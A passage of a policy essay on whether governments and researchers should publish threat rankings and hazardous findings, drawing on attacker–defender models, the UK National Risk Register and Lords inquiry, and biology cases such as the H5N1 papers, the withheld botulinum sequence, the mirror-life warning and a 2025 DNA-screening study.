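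The model also implies that protecting targets one by one is hopeless when there are very many of them and attackers have no preference among them. Fake calls to relatives fit this description, since almost anyone with a telephone is a target. Bier suggests instead making attacks harder or more expensive, for instance through better intelligence work.

None of this supports publishing a threat ranking. In the model, the defender reveals its protection, and the attacker already knows how much harm the defender would suffer at each target. A ranking would reveal those levels of harm. Bier acknowledges that secrecy or even decoys might work better if attackers were unsure what the defender valued and tried to infer it from what the defender protected.

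### When secrecy wins

Powell reached a different conclusion from Bier and colleagues because his defender has private information about which sites are weak. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) showed that honesty about defences is at least as good as secrecy or lying if the attacker already knows everything relevant about the defender, but that secrecy or lying can be better if the defender has private information.

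A ranking of familiar threats with well-known weaknesses is close to the first situation, while a ranking that records which defences its compilers privately think would fail is clearly in the second.

Secrecy also helps when a defender cannot spread its protection evenly. Bier gives the example of air marshals, the armed guards who travel on some passenger flights. A marshal can't be split between flights, and announcing which flights have one would send attackers to the rest. Keeping the schedule secret makes every flight risky to attack.

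A small leak can greatly weaken this kind of secrecy. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards, in which the defender's average result is zero if the attacker learns nothing. Suppose the guards cover either both of the first two targets or neither, and the attacker finds out whether the first has a guard. With probability 2/3 it does, so the attacker knows the second is covered too and attacks one of the others, for a loss of 1. Otherwise the attacker strikes the first target, for a loss of 2. The average loss is 4/3, although the attacker learned about only one target. A better mix of guarded pairs reduces the loss when the first target has a guard from 1 to 1/3. Publishing part of a ranking creates the same problem if readers can work out the withheld entries from the published ones.

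Bier adds that some attackers prefer well-defended targets, either for the challenge or for the publicity, so announcing a strong defence would attract them. A defender that has spent its money badly may also prefer secrecy, because disclosing its defences would direct attackers to the valuable targets it neglected.

Publishing a false threat ranking would be poor policy, even though lying helps the defender in some models. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) describes a defender who finds police patrols politically damaging. The defender builds longer-term defences but falsely announces patrols, which deters an attacker whom only patrols would deter. The lie lasts only one round if the attacker later sees what the defender did. The attacker is also the only audience in the model, whereas a false ranking would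 mislead the hospitals and banks that rely on it to decide what to protect.

### Silence as a signal

An attacker may learn something from a defender's silence. Zhuang and colleagues examined this with a defender who could be strong or weak, and an attacker who began 90% sure that the defender was weak. The defender could tell the truth about its defences, lie or stay silent. They made telling the truth cost the least, so that cost alone would not explain silence.

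When an attack required few resources, the attacker attacked regardless, and when it required a great many, the attacker never did. In both cases the defender told the truth, since hiding it gained nothing. Between these extremes, the strong defender sometimes stayed silent to distinguish itself from the weak one. At one level of required resources, the weak defender copied this silence a third of the time. Silence then raised the probability that the defender was strong from 10% to 25%, but the attacker still attacked a silent defender 85% of the time.

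Silence meant strength in that case only because of how the strong defender behaved, and it can just as easily suggest weakness. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), which urges software makers to publish their lists of threats and countermeasures, points out that if a maker leaves out a threat it has already dealt with, the omission looks like an oversight to outsiders, even though it isn't dangerous in itself.

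A warning can also reveal more than its publisher intends. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models an AI laboratory that finds a hazard and decides whether to publish proof of it. The warning helps people defend themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made enough progress to discover the hazard, and speed up its own research. Because the laboratory chooses when to warn, the rival infers less progress from the warning, even if it fully believes in the hazard. Silence is also ambiguous, because the laboratory may have found nothing, or may have found a hazard and decided that the drawbacks of reporting it were too great.

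If an institute withholds only alarming scores, readers can infer that a missing score is alarming. The institute reveals less if it decides what to withhold before it knows the results. For example, if it withholds every threat's score for weak defences, the missing scores reveal nothing about any particular threat. Powell's defender protects its secret in a similar way when it spends the same way whatever its weaknesses are.

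### Attackers who differ, and probabilities that are guesses

These models fit new technologies badly. Most have only one attacker, or one at a time, who chooses carefully. A threat such as voice cloning attracts organised fraudsters, bored teenagers and perhaps foreign governments, and publication affects each of them differently.

The result depends heavily on how skilled the new attackers are. In the worked example, they were as likely to succeed as the existing ones. Suppose instead that they are novices with a 0.1 chance of success, and that the defence reduces everyone's chance by the same 40%. The extra loss in the first year is then only 0.5 units, and the yearly saving is 1.7, so recovery takes less than four months. If the same number of added attacks come from specialists with a 0.8 chance of success, the yearly loss settles at 5.4 units and the extra loss is never recovered.

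Some attackers do not respond to defences. Shan and Zhuang (2013) regard the usual assumption that terrorists are fully rational as limiting, and relax it in the model they present in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*. If an attacker never reads rankings and ignores defences, publication can neither give them ideas nor deter them. It can help only by making their attacks less likely to succeed.

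Defenders may also be wrong about what attackers want. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found two ways this can undermine openness about defences. A government that greatly underestimates how much attackers value the targets may waste money by protecting the most valuable ones too heavily, while one that greatly overestimates it may suffer more damage because it left the low-value targets undefended. When few people have yet misused a technology, the government has little past behaviour to help it correct its beliefs.

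The largest difficulty is that nobody can measure most of the probabilities. In the worked example, publication raised the attack probability from 0.10 to 0.15, and recovering the loss took five years. With a rise to 0.11, recovery would have taken less than four months, and with a rise to 0.17, the loss would never have been recovered. No one forecasting the misuse of a new technology can reliably tell these probabilities apart.

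An assessor can instead calculate how large an increase in attacks would cancel out the benefit of publication. If a defence would cut an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, publication eventually lowers expected harm unless it raises the number of attacks by two-thirds or more. Experts who could not justify a particular attack probability may still be able to judge whether an increase that large is plausible, and for which attackers. The assessor should also try several estimates of the exposure window, because a defence that takes five years to put in place may be obsolete before it has prevented as much harm as publication caused.

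The assessor can also publish this reasoning without the numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested a model's structure is often more useful to share than its raw values, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. A hospital could put its own estimates into the formula, and an outside critic could check whether the formula accounts for diverted attacks and the exposure window.

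## Judging what publication gains in accountability and coordination

Publishing a ranking lowers expected harm only if someone uses it well. People who favour openness expect outsiders to correct mistakes, money to move towards the worst threats, organisations to prepare for the same threats, and citizens to judge officials' decisions. The United Kingdom is a good place to test these expectations, because its government compiles a secret ranking and has published a version of it since 2008.

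### The secret assessment and the public register

The secret document is the National Security Risk Assessment. According to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the 2019 edition covered about 130 risks, from natural hazards to deliberate attacks. For each risk, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version, excluding very unlikely extremes. The department scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and then leads preparations for it. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates other departments, compiles the results at two levels of secrecy, Official-Sensitive and Secret.

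The public version is the National Risk Register, which the government wrote mainly for emergency planners and businesses. Only part of it is a threat ranking, since it lists attacks alongside floods and accidents. Experience with the other entries is still useful for judging what publication gains, but it shows little about the dangers of publishing, because floods and accidents involve no adversary who could exploit the information.

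Local resilience forums, where police, fire services, councils and hospitals plan together for emergencies, fall between these two audiences. They receive printed copies of the Official-Sensitive assessment but not the Secret one.

### The Lords inquiry

In October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the House of Lords set up a committee to examine this system. It heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. Several witnesses said that secrecy obstructed the people the assessment was supposed to help.

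Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that checks the assessment's entries on natural hazards, said that some of those bodies lacked the security clearance to read everything they were meant to review. The committee itself learned how officials scored likelihood from private correspondence with the Cabinet Office. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the office that produced the assessment, said that finding independent challenge was probably the highest priority for the next edition.

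Local responders had a similar complaint. Fiona Twycross said the government often asked the forums to make plans without giving them information it already had. John Barradell wanted to know what central government was doing about each risk, so that his forum could work on the rest.

The committee obtained the Official-Sensitive assessment in June 2021 and concluded that much of it did not need to be secret. This judgement deserves more weight than the witnesses' complaints because the committee's members had read the secret material. They called for a "presumption of publication", under which the government would publish the Official-Sensitive content unless doing so posed a direct risk to national security. If the government had to withhold its analysis of a threat, it should at least tell the forums enough to prepare for the consequences.

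The inquiry was about disruptive national hazards, so its case for openness is strongest for floods, pandemics and failing infrastructure. David Blagden, a lecturer in international security, told the committee that there were very good reasons for some secrecy about malicious risks, but he objected to treating the other risks the same way.

### "Transparent by default"

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) moved a long way towards the committee's position. For the first time, it followed the structure, content and method of the classified assessment. It described 89 risks under a policy of being "transparent by default". In a small number of cases, it left out highly sensitive information for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality.

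The 2023 register also explained how officials score deliberate attacks. They assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets, then combine the three judgements into one percentage. A reader who sees only that percentage cannot tell whether a threat ranks highly because attackers are keen or because the target is weak. Showing only the combined figure protects the most sensitive of the three judgements, but it also keeps a company from learning whether its own weakness raised the score.

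The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on a classified assessment that officials update continuously. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026 and contains 95 risks, made up of 87 separate entries and eight linked scenarios. It plots attacks on the same grid of likelihood and impact as storms and power cuts. According to the government's accompanying guide, "some highly sensitive areas are not published or individually listed", which tells readers about the omission without drawing attention to any particular threat.

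The policy does not cover everything the government knows about national risks. In June 2026 the MP Adrian Ramsay complained in the Commons that an intelligence assessment of ecosystem collapse had come out only in redacted form, and only after the campaign group Green Alliance made a freedom of information request. He asked when MPs would see the rest (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Whether readers correct mistakes

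The 2017 register predicted that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in the UK. When the Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023, the peer who opened the debate put the COVID-19 death toll at about 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

The comparison is slightly unfair because the government had a separate entry for pandemic influenza, which it placed among the gravest risks, and it expected plans for influenza to work for similar diseases. It wrongly assumed that a new disease other than influenza would not spread widely. Still, the figure of 100 deaths was on a public website for more than two years before the pandemic, and publishing it did not lead to a correction.

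Publishing a register does not guarantee that anyone will notice what it omits, though an omission should be easier for outsiders to spot than a bad estimate, since they need only read the list. The registers of 2008 and March 2010 did not mention volcanoes, and in April 2010 an Icelandic eruption closed 300 European airports and disrupted the journeys of seven million people. Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland".

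Blagden argued that outsiders could not challenge the government's assumptions because it said too little about what lay behind its estimates, which may be one reason why publication corrected so little. A virologist who saw only the figure of 100 deaths would not have known which assumption to dispute. Publishing the reasons as well is the remedy for natural hazards, but it is harder to do for attacks because an attacker may learn from the reasons which obstacles matter.

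Secrecy did no better in either case. Government scientists reviewed the full assessment and missed the same things.

Most of the recent corrections have followed real events. The UK Government's guide says its new entry on digital failure builds on the global IT outage of July 2024, and its entry on national power cuts uses lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the government's pandemic scenario assumed influenza until COVID-19, and now allows for all five routes by which diseases spread. The UK Health Security Agency has also published its first ranking of health risks, which puts respiratory infections that could cause a pandemic at the top.

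A public register at least lets people ask about omissions. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the risks under review and treats AI as a chronic, or long-term, risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a separate public document, covers 26 such risks. Loss of control is not among the new entries described in the guide to the July register.

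### What reviewers with access found

Outside reviewers had full access to the secret bioterrorism assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and, according to Parnell and colleagues, examined every detail and interviewed the people who had produced it. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported "mathematical and statistical mistakes that have corrupted results" and models far more detailed than the data could support.

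Dozens of specialists in biological weapons had already supplied probabilities for the DHS model, but the faults that the review found were largely in the modelling, and finding them took other skills. A few reviewers could find the statistical mistakes because they had the whole model. Publishing the order of the 28 agents would not have helped, because readers cannot find such mistakes in a list of results.

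Outside reviewers can also bring practical experience. *Panel* (Government Executive, 2010) described another Research Council review, of the risk of an accidental release from a proposed DHS laboratory in Kansas. According to James Roth, an Iowa State University professor on the panel, DHS had not accounted for the routine cleaning of large animal pens, which could release far more airborne material than DHS had assumed.

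Restricted review is slow, however. DHS (2008) received a draft of the bioterrorism report in January 2008 to check for sensitive material, and expected the final version to come out on 26 September. By then the department had produced a 2008 edition of the assessment, though Parnell and colleagues say its changes would not have altered the committee's findings.

DHS also disputed some of the criticism. Attachments to its technical reply include a document on "alleged" mathematical errors and a letter to the president of the National Academies about a recommendation supporting the committee's call to discard the assessment. On its website, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", leaving itself to decide which ones qualified.

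Because the Research Council published its report, other experts and members of Congress could follow this dispute and ask what DHS had changed. If the report had stayed secret, the department could have shelved it unnoticed. The reviewers needed access to the ranking to find its errors, but only their verdict had to be public to put pressure on DHS to correct them. Outside reviews of AI developers could work the same way.

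### Whether rankings move money

The British government publicly ranked a pandemic among its gravest security risks for a decade, yet the House of Lords committee found the country unprepared for one. Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the committee that the Department for Education had no specific policy for responding to a pandemic. The Cabinet Office had no power to audit other departments' plans. Parliament could have used the published register to question ministers, but Pickles said Parliament's last report on pandemic risk was more than ten years old.

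David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how to communicate risk, told the committee that any single disaster is unlikely to happen during one government's term, so ministers who pay for preparations will probably get no credit for them. Publishing a ranking does not change this unless somebody regularly checks what ministers have done in response. The committee therefore proposed annual audits of departments' preparations and an annual debate in both Houses. In January 2026 the Lords appointed a new committee on national resilience, which the Hazards Forum (2026) says was due to report by 30 November.

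Even where a ranking has changed British plans, publishing it may not have caused the change. The Cabinet Office says the government develops its plans for the most severe risks from the classified assessment. The government could do that without publishing anything.

A public ranking directed spending in the United States. In June 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) met with outside experts to assess biological agents that terrorists might use. It sorted the agents into three categories based on how much illness and death they could cause, how easily they could spread, how much fear they would provoke and what special preparations they required. Rotz and colleagues at the CDC explained the method in an open medical journal in 2002. Parnell and colleagues cite that article when they describe the natural pathogens in the secret DHS assessment.

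Congress greatly increased funding for biodefence, mainly because of the anthrax attacks of 2001. The CDC's categories of biological agents helped determine where the extra money went. In February 2002, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main US funder of research on infections, published a research agenda for the agents in the top category.

This could hardly have worked if the categories had been secret, because the institute funds university laboratories and companies across the country, and its applicants had to know which agents were priorities. A secret ranking can work for a defence ministry that spends its own budget, but not for a funder that wants proposals from thousands of strangers.

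Because the government's priorities were public, scientists could also object to them. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health, arguing that the emphasis on biodefence was drawing money away from diseases that mattered more to public health. The director disputed this.

The US National Academies went further in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), which ranked ways people might misuse synthetic biology. The Department of Defense requested the study, and anyone can read it. The committee sorted about a dozen capabilities into broad levels of concern, judging each by how usable the technology was, how well it would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need and how far defenders could limit the harm. It also discussed the obstacles holding each capability back and the developments that might remove them.

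Publishing that analysis made the ranking more durable, because readers can revise its judgements when the technology changes. It also created a larger information hazard than the CDC's categories did, because attackers could read about the obstacles too. The 2018 ranking's effect on budgets is harder to trace than that of the CDC's categories, which a funding agency adopted by name.

### Reaching the people who have to act

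A register can be public for years without reaching the people it is meant for. Leigh Pomlett, representing the supply chain industry, told the House of Lords committee that he and his organisation had not known the register existed, though the government had been publishing it for more than twelve years. His industry would have to keep shops and hospitals supplied in almost any emergency. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, doubted that many people knew of the register. Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible, said nobody expected the public to look for it on the government's website.

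The local forums wanted more detail in their restricted document, but they were using it because someone had delivered it to them. When the holder of a ranking knows exactly who has to act, sending it directly may achieve more than publishing it. Publication is most useful when the holder cannot list everyone who needs the information, as with small firms or future suppliers.

The best evidence of coordination would be a count of companies and forums that changed their plans after reading the register. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* measures household preparedness instead. Of the 10,791 adults surveyed between February and May 2026, only 13% thought their household was largely or totally prepared for an emergency, the same proportion as in 2025, while 50% felt slightly prepared or not prepared at all.

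This is weak evidence against the register, because the government has aimed recent editions at professionals and the survey ended two months before the 2026 edition appeared. But the results suggest that worry alone does little to improve preparedness. The share of people who thought war was likely to affect their area within two years rose from 19% to 28%, yet households felt no better prepared. *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready*, a University of Leeds briefing, likewise notes that people who are more concerned about a risk are not always better prepared for it.

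### Consent

There is a democratic argument for publication even if it changes no budgets and corrects no mistakes. Two former chief scientific advisers, Beddington and Sir Mark Walport, told the House of Lords committee that people have a moral right to know about the risks they face. Governments decide which dangers to reduce and which to tolerate, and voters cannot judge those decisions without knowing what the dangers are.

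Reviewers with security clearance cannot consent for everyone else, but elected representatives partly can. The committee proposed a joint committee of both Houses with access to the classified assessment. Its members could tell the public whether the government's priorities were reasonable, but voters would have to trust them, and many may not. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 adults reported in Civil Service World's *Survey shows low public confidence in government's crisis capabilities*, 52% said they would not trust the government to be transparent about its actions in a crisis.

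Voters can judge and consent to a government's priorities if they know which threats it has listed, roughly how it ranks them and what it is doing about each. The exact scores and the weaknesses of particular defences would add little.

The four gains therefore call for different audiences and different parts of a ranking.

| Gain | Who has to see the ranking | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | A few independent reviewers with the right skills and clearance | Everything, including the method and data; the public needs their verdict |
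| Funding | Officials, if they spend the money themselves; the public, if they invite proposals | The priorities and broad reasons for them |
| Shared priorities | Everyone who has to respond | The consequences to prepare for, and who is responsible for what |
| Democratic consent | The public | The list, a rough order and the government's response |

Suppose the institute that studied voice cloning is unsure whether to publish its entry on fake emergency announcements. It could give the whole ranking to a statistician, a fraud investigator and a broadcast engineer, and publish their report. It could warn broadcasters privately, since there are few enough to contact. But if it wants companies it has never heard of to invent ways to detect cloned voices, it will have to say publicly that the problem matters.

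### Pressure on the scores

Publishing a ranking can make it less accurate, because departments may score risks less honestly when the public will see the scores. In Britain, the department that scores a risk is also responsible for preparing for it. If it publishes a high score and has done little to prepare, journalists and opposition politicians will ask why, so it has a reason to choose a lower score. A department that wants a larger budget has a reason to choose a higher one.

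Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that the process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". That testimony came before the government aligned the public register with the classified assessment, so it does not show how officials behave when more of their work is open to inspection. Secrecy can serve political purposes too, and the committee thought the government used it excessively, partly because it feared criticism.

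Ricketts recommended separating the estimates from the decisions, with officials assessing the risks first and ministers then questioning the results and taking responsibility for the priorities. Independent reviewers can help protect the estimates. The Cabinet Office now has expert panels examine the risks, and each panel's independent chair could object if a score fell for no good reason. Officials could also finalize the scores before anyone decides which ones to publish.

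### Alarm

The House of Lords committee found no evidence that telling the public about risks and how to prepare for them causes panic, which governments sometimes give as a reason for secrecy. Dame Sue Ion, a nuclear engineer, told the committee that the stress of evacuation after the Fukushima accident had done far more harm than the radiation. She said that people's fears were often unfounded and that experts had found it almost impossible to get the facts across. Her example suggests that governments should explain risks well before an emergency.

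Most of this evidence concerns hazards and accidents, not deliberate threats. Attackers can exploit fear, as Zawahiri's message about biological weapons shows, so a frightening announcement about a deliberate threat may do harm even if nobody panics. A warning can also weaken the system it is meant to protect. If the government named fake emergency announcements as the country's greatest voice-cloning threat, some people might ignore a real emergency announcement.

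## What biology's decisions about hazardous research show

Since at least 2001, biologists have been deciding whether to publish findings that might help an attacker, and they have often argued about it in public. Their research papers contain methods and data that a threat ranking leaves out, but the editors and officials involved faced much the same choice as someone holding a ranking. They usually had to decide quickly, with little evidence about who would benefit from publication.

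### How oversight began

*Dual-use research of concern* is legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. The word "directly" keeps the category small. Without it, the definition would cover most of biology, since most of it could help an attacker somehow. Lewis and colleagues point out that even discovering how a common medicine works might help someone trying to make it ineffective.

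In 2001, Australian researchers seeking a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a mouse virus that had become unexpectedly dangerous in their laboratory. Some readers feared that someone could do the same to smallpox, a related virus, and thought the paper should not have been published. The Australian government considered publication safer, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper had helped biosecurity by showing that countries could not rely on the smallpox vaccine alone, which prompted work on drugs.

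The US National Research Council addressed hazardous research in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out, such as showing how to make a vaccine ineffective. The committee wanted scientists and journals to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a national board. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in March 2004. It can recommend that a journal cut material from a paper, but it cannot order the journal to.

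The committee's list of seven experiments was close to a threat ranking, except that it was unordered. It had to be public because researchers were supposed to compare their plans with it. It described worrying results without explaining how to achieve them.

### The food supply paper of 2005

The first hard case came before the board had met. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and his graduate student Yifan Liu had modelled a deliberate poisoning of the US milk supply. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper on 25 May 2005. The Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal to withdraw the paper, calling it a "road map for terrorists" (FAS Project on Government Secrecy, 2005).

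The journal held the paper for about four weeks while the academy talked to officials, then released it on 28 June. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the journal made no substantive changes. The department had obtained only a delay, and its spokesman said that it still disagreed with the decision.

Bruce Alberts, the president of the academy, defended publication in an editorial. According to Fox News, he said the paper contained nothing important to a terrorist that was not already on the web. He also thought openness would lead to action on safety. The government's guidelines for the industry were voluntary, and HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* (2005) quotes his view that an informed public and state governments could help achieve full compliance. Wein told Check that he had seen "no perceptible move" in industry or government towards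 taking deliberate attacks seriously.

Some scientists who had reviewed the paper thought its assumptions were alarmist and wanted experts to rebut it, which would have been difficult if the journal had suppressed it. But their criticism also weakens the case for publication. If the paper overstated the danger, it risked repeating the mistake William Cohen made with his bag of sugar, and a rebuttal seldom reaches everyone who read the original claim.

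Alberts's argument about the web is also incomplete. Each fact may have been available, but Wein and Liu had assembled the facts into a scenario and estimated how many people it would harm, which could save an attacker some effort. Their work could also save effort for a regulator, who was much more likely to read the journal.

No one has publicly linked an attack to the paper. The dispute certainly made the paper better known, but Wein had already described the scenario in the *New York Times* that May, so the department was asking for secrecy about an idea that was already public.

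### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. The US government had funded the work. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

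The government asked the advisory board to review both. In late 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Alberts, by then the editor of *Science*, was willing to print a shortened paper if the government found a way to give the full version to scientists who needed it. Officials had no system for doing this and failed to create one in the following months. They had to deal with export controls and freedom of information law, and nobody had decided who would judge which scientists qualified.

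Influenza researchers halted this kind of experiment in January 2012, intending to stop for 60 days, but did not resume until a year later. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the participants, mainly influenza and public health specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's.

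Since the first recommendation, the authors had clarified their results, which now looked less immediately open to misuse than the board had feared. Public health officials had argued that laboratories monitoring bird flu could use the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board had also learned that it could not count on a private channel for sharing details removed from the paper, so redaction would have kept them from the monitoring laboratories as well. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce a favourable answer.

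*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included. The Dutch government had first insisted that Fouchier get an export licence.

The reversal doesn't prove that the original objection was mistaken, since a third of the board still objected to one of the papers after seeing all the evidence. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. Opponents thought the scientists were creating a danger that might never have existed, while supporters thought it might arise naturally anyway. Publishing the details helps people who would misuse them, but if supporters are right, withholding them gives an undetected natural virus a better chance of spreading.

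The attempt at redaction came too late to conceal that the experiment could succeed, which was the information easiest to spread. Fouchier had announced it at a conference before the board saw the paper. The public then learned from months of coverage that a government panel considered the work dangerous enough to censor. Lewis and colleagues warn that such public outrage shows attackers which approaches worry experts, and may even reward researchers who want notoriety.

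American officials responded by trying to review such projects before they began. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the policy on dual-use research they issued in March 2012 and the two further documents they issued in February 2013. They stopped funding some of the research in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review panel. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed.

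### The withheld botulinum sequence

In 2013 two researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They thought existing antitoxins would not work against it, so they asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them publish without the genetic sequence. The journal agreed, on the grounds that no treatment yet existed.

The authors made this decision voluntarily, and it followed a sensible principle. If a threat has no defence, its discoverers can wait to publish until one exists, so that the threat is never public while people are defenceless against it. But the authors had also withheld the sequence from the people who might have built the defence. Lewis and colleagues observe that the restriction sharply limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment.

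Secrecy also delayed the discovery that the alarm was largely mistaken. The journal had justified it on the grounds that no treatment existed, but when other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin and that the toxin was less novel than the first papers had suggested. The sequence became public within about two years of the original papers.

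Paul Keim, who had chaired the advisory board during the H5N1 dispute, argued in a commentary on the episode that scientists have an ethical duty to let others counter a potential harm, and that it would be wrong to obstruct competitors for personal or commercial reasons. His point holds even if the California researchers acted in good faith, as they seem to have done. A laboratory that withholds data for safety also becomes the only one able to work on it, so someone without a stake in the research should decide how long the restriction lasts.

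### Three rules for hazardous information

Lewis and colleagues used the mouse virus, bird flu and botulinum cases to develop three rules. The first is to anticipate which work will produce hazardous information and decide beforehand how to handle it. They advise assessors not only to check lists of dangerous organisms but also to ask whether a result would add much to what is already widely available, and whether it could replace something that attackers lack, such as money or equipment. Assessors should also consider whether a finding that is useless today might become dangerous when some technique gets cheaper.

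Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. This advice has limits, because in the botulinum case caution prolonged the uncertainty. They partly address this problem by saying that information that clarifies a hazard is especially valuable. A cautious holder should therefore restrict general access to the material but send it quickly to people who can test it.

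Their next rule is to compare how much the information helps good and bad actors, which depends on the number and skill of the attackers. If only a few sophisticated groups could carry out an attack, easily discovered information can circulate widely, because those groups probably have it or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even information that an expert could rediscover in an afternoon may be risky to publicise, because most of them would never find it themselves. Lewis and colleagues also consider the worst plausible outcome. They imagined that the botulinum sequence could lead to a new weapon of terror, but that the mouse virus work could lead to an altered smallpox virus that threatened civilisation, so they set a higher bar for publishing the mouse virus work.

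The last rule is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. This may mean checking who receives it, or publishing a result without drawing attention to its possible misuse. Lewis and colleagues also mention relying on technical jargon and on the practical skill that papers leave out, but they doubt that these obstacles will last as science becomes more accessible. Readers can now ask an AI model to explain the jargon.

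### The warning about mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. *Mirror life* would be an organism built from molecules with the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, but a few laboratories had been working on its parts, and some scientists hoped to create a complete mirror cell.

On 12 December 2024, thirty-eight scientists published a warning in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that mirror bacteria might cause severe and irreversible harm to people, animals and plants. They recommended that no one create such bacteria, and that funders not fund work with that goal, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. The signatories included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been trying to build a mirror cell and had stopped.

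The authors judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and this timing was central to their case for speaking out. An attacker who read the warning could not yet act on it, because even the best laboratories lacked most of the necessary technology. The people most likely to create mirror life soon were well-meaning researchers, who were unlikely to avoid a danger they had never heard of. Changing course was also easy, because few careers and almost no commercial products depended on making a mirror organism. A warning ten years later might have faced an established industry.

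Secrecy would have been awkward in any case. The signatories wanted every relevant laboratory and funder to change its plans, and they could not have written privately to scientists who had not yet entered the field. They also needed immunologists, ecologists and chemists to check the argument for mistakes. Writers had already been speculating about mirror organisms for decades.

The main objection is that restrictions are premature. Nobody can test the worst predictions without making a living mirror cell, and a frightening label could discourage research on mirror-image molecules, some of which may make useful medicines. The scientists who warned about mirror cells tried to prevent this by supporting continued work on the molecules and opposing only the creation of living cells. Critics may reasonably reply that funders and journalists do not always make that distinction.

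A warning about a distant threat can also attract attackers who are willing to wait. Lewis and colleagues cite the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. Japan took the ban as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and began its own programme. A government today could draw the same conclusion about mirror life and would have ten years to prepare. This risk is the most serious weakness in the case for publishing the warning, but secrecy would have done little to reduce it. A state with capable biologists could have noticed the danger itself, while well-meaning laboratories carried on developing the technology needed to create mirror life.

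The warning has changed policy unusually quickly. Nineteen months later, in July 2026, a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the American policy, reported that by September no government had passed a law against such research and scientists remained divided.

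### The 2025 paper on DNA-order screening

Researchers can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 a team led by Microsoft researchers, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that some of this software failed to recognise. They published the finding in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

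The team spent most of the intervening period getting the screening software fixed. They privately told the US government and the software's makers about the flaw, and the makers developed and distributed updates. Software companies call this approach *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. By the time the paper appeared, the updated tools detected an average of about 97% of the designs the team considered most likely to work.

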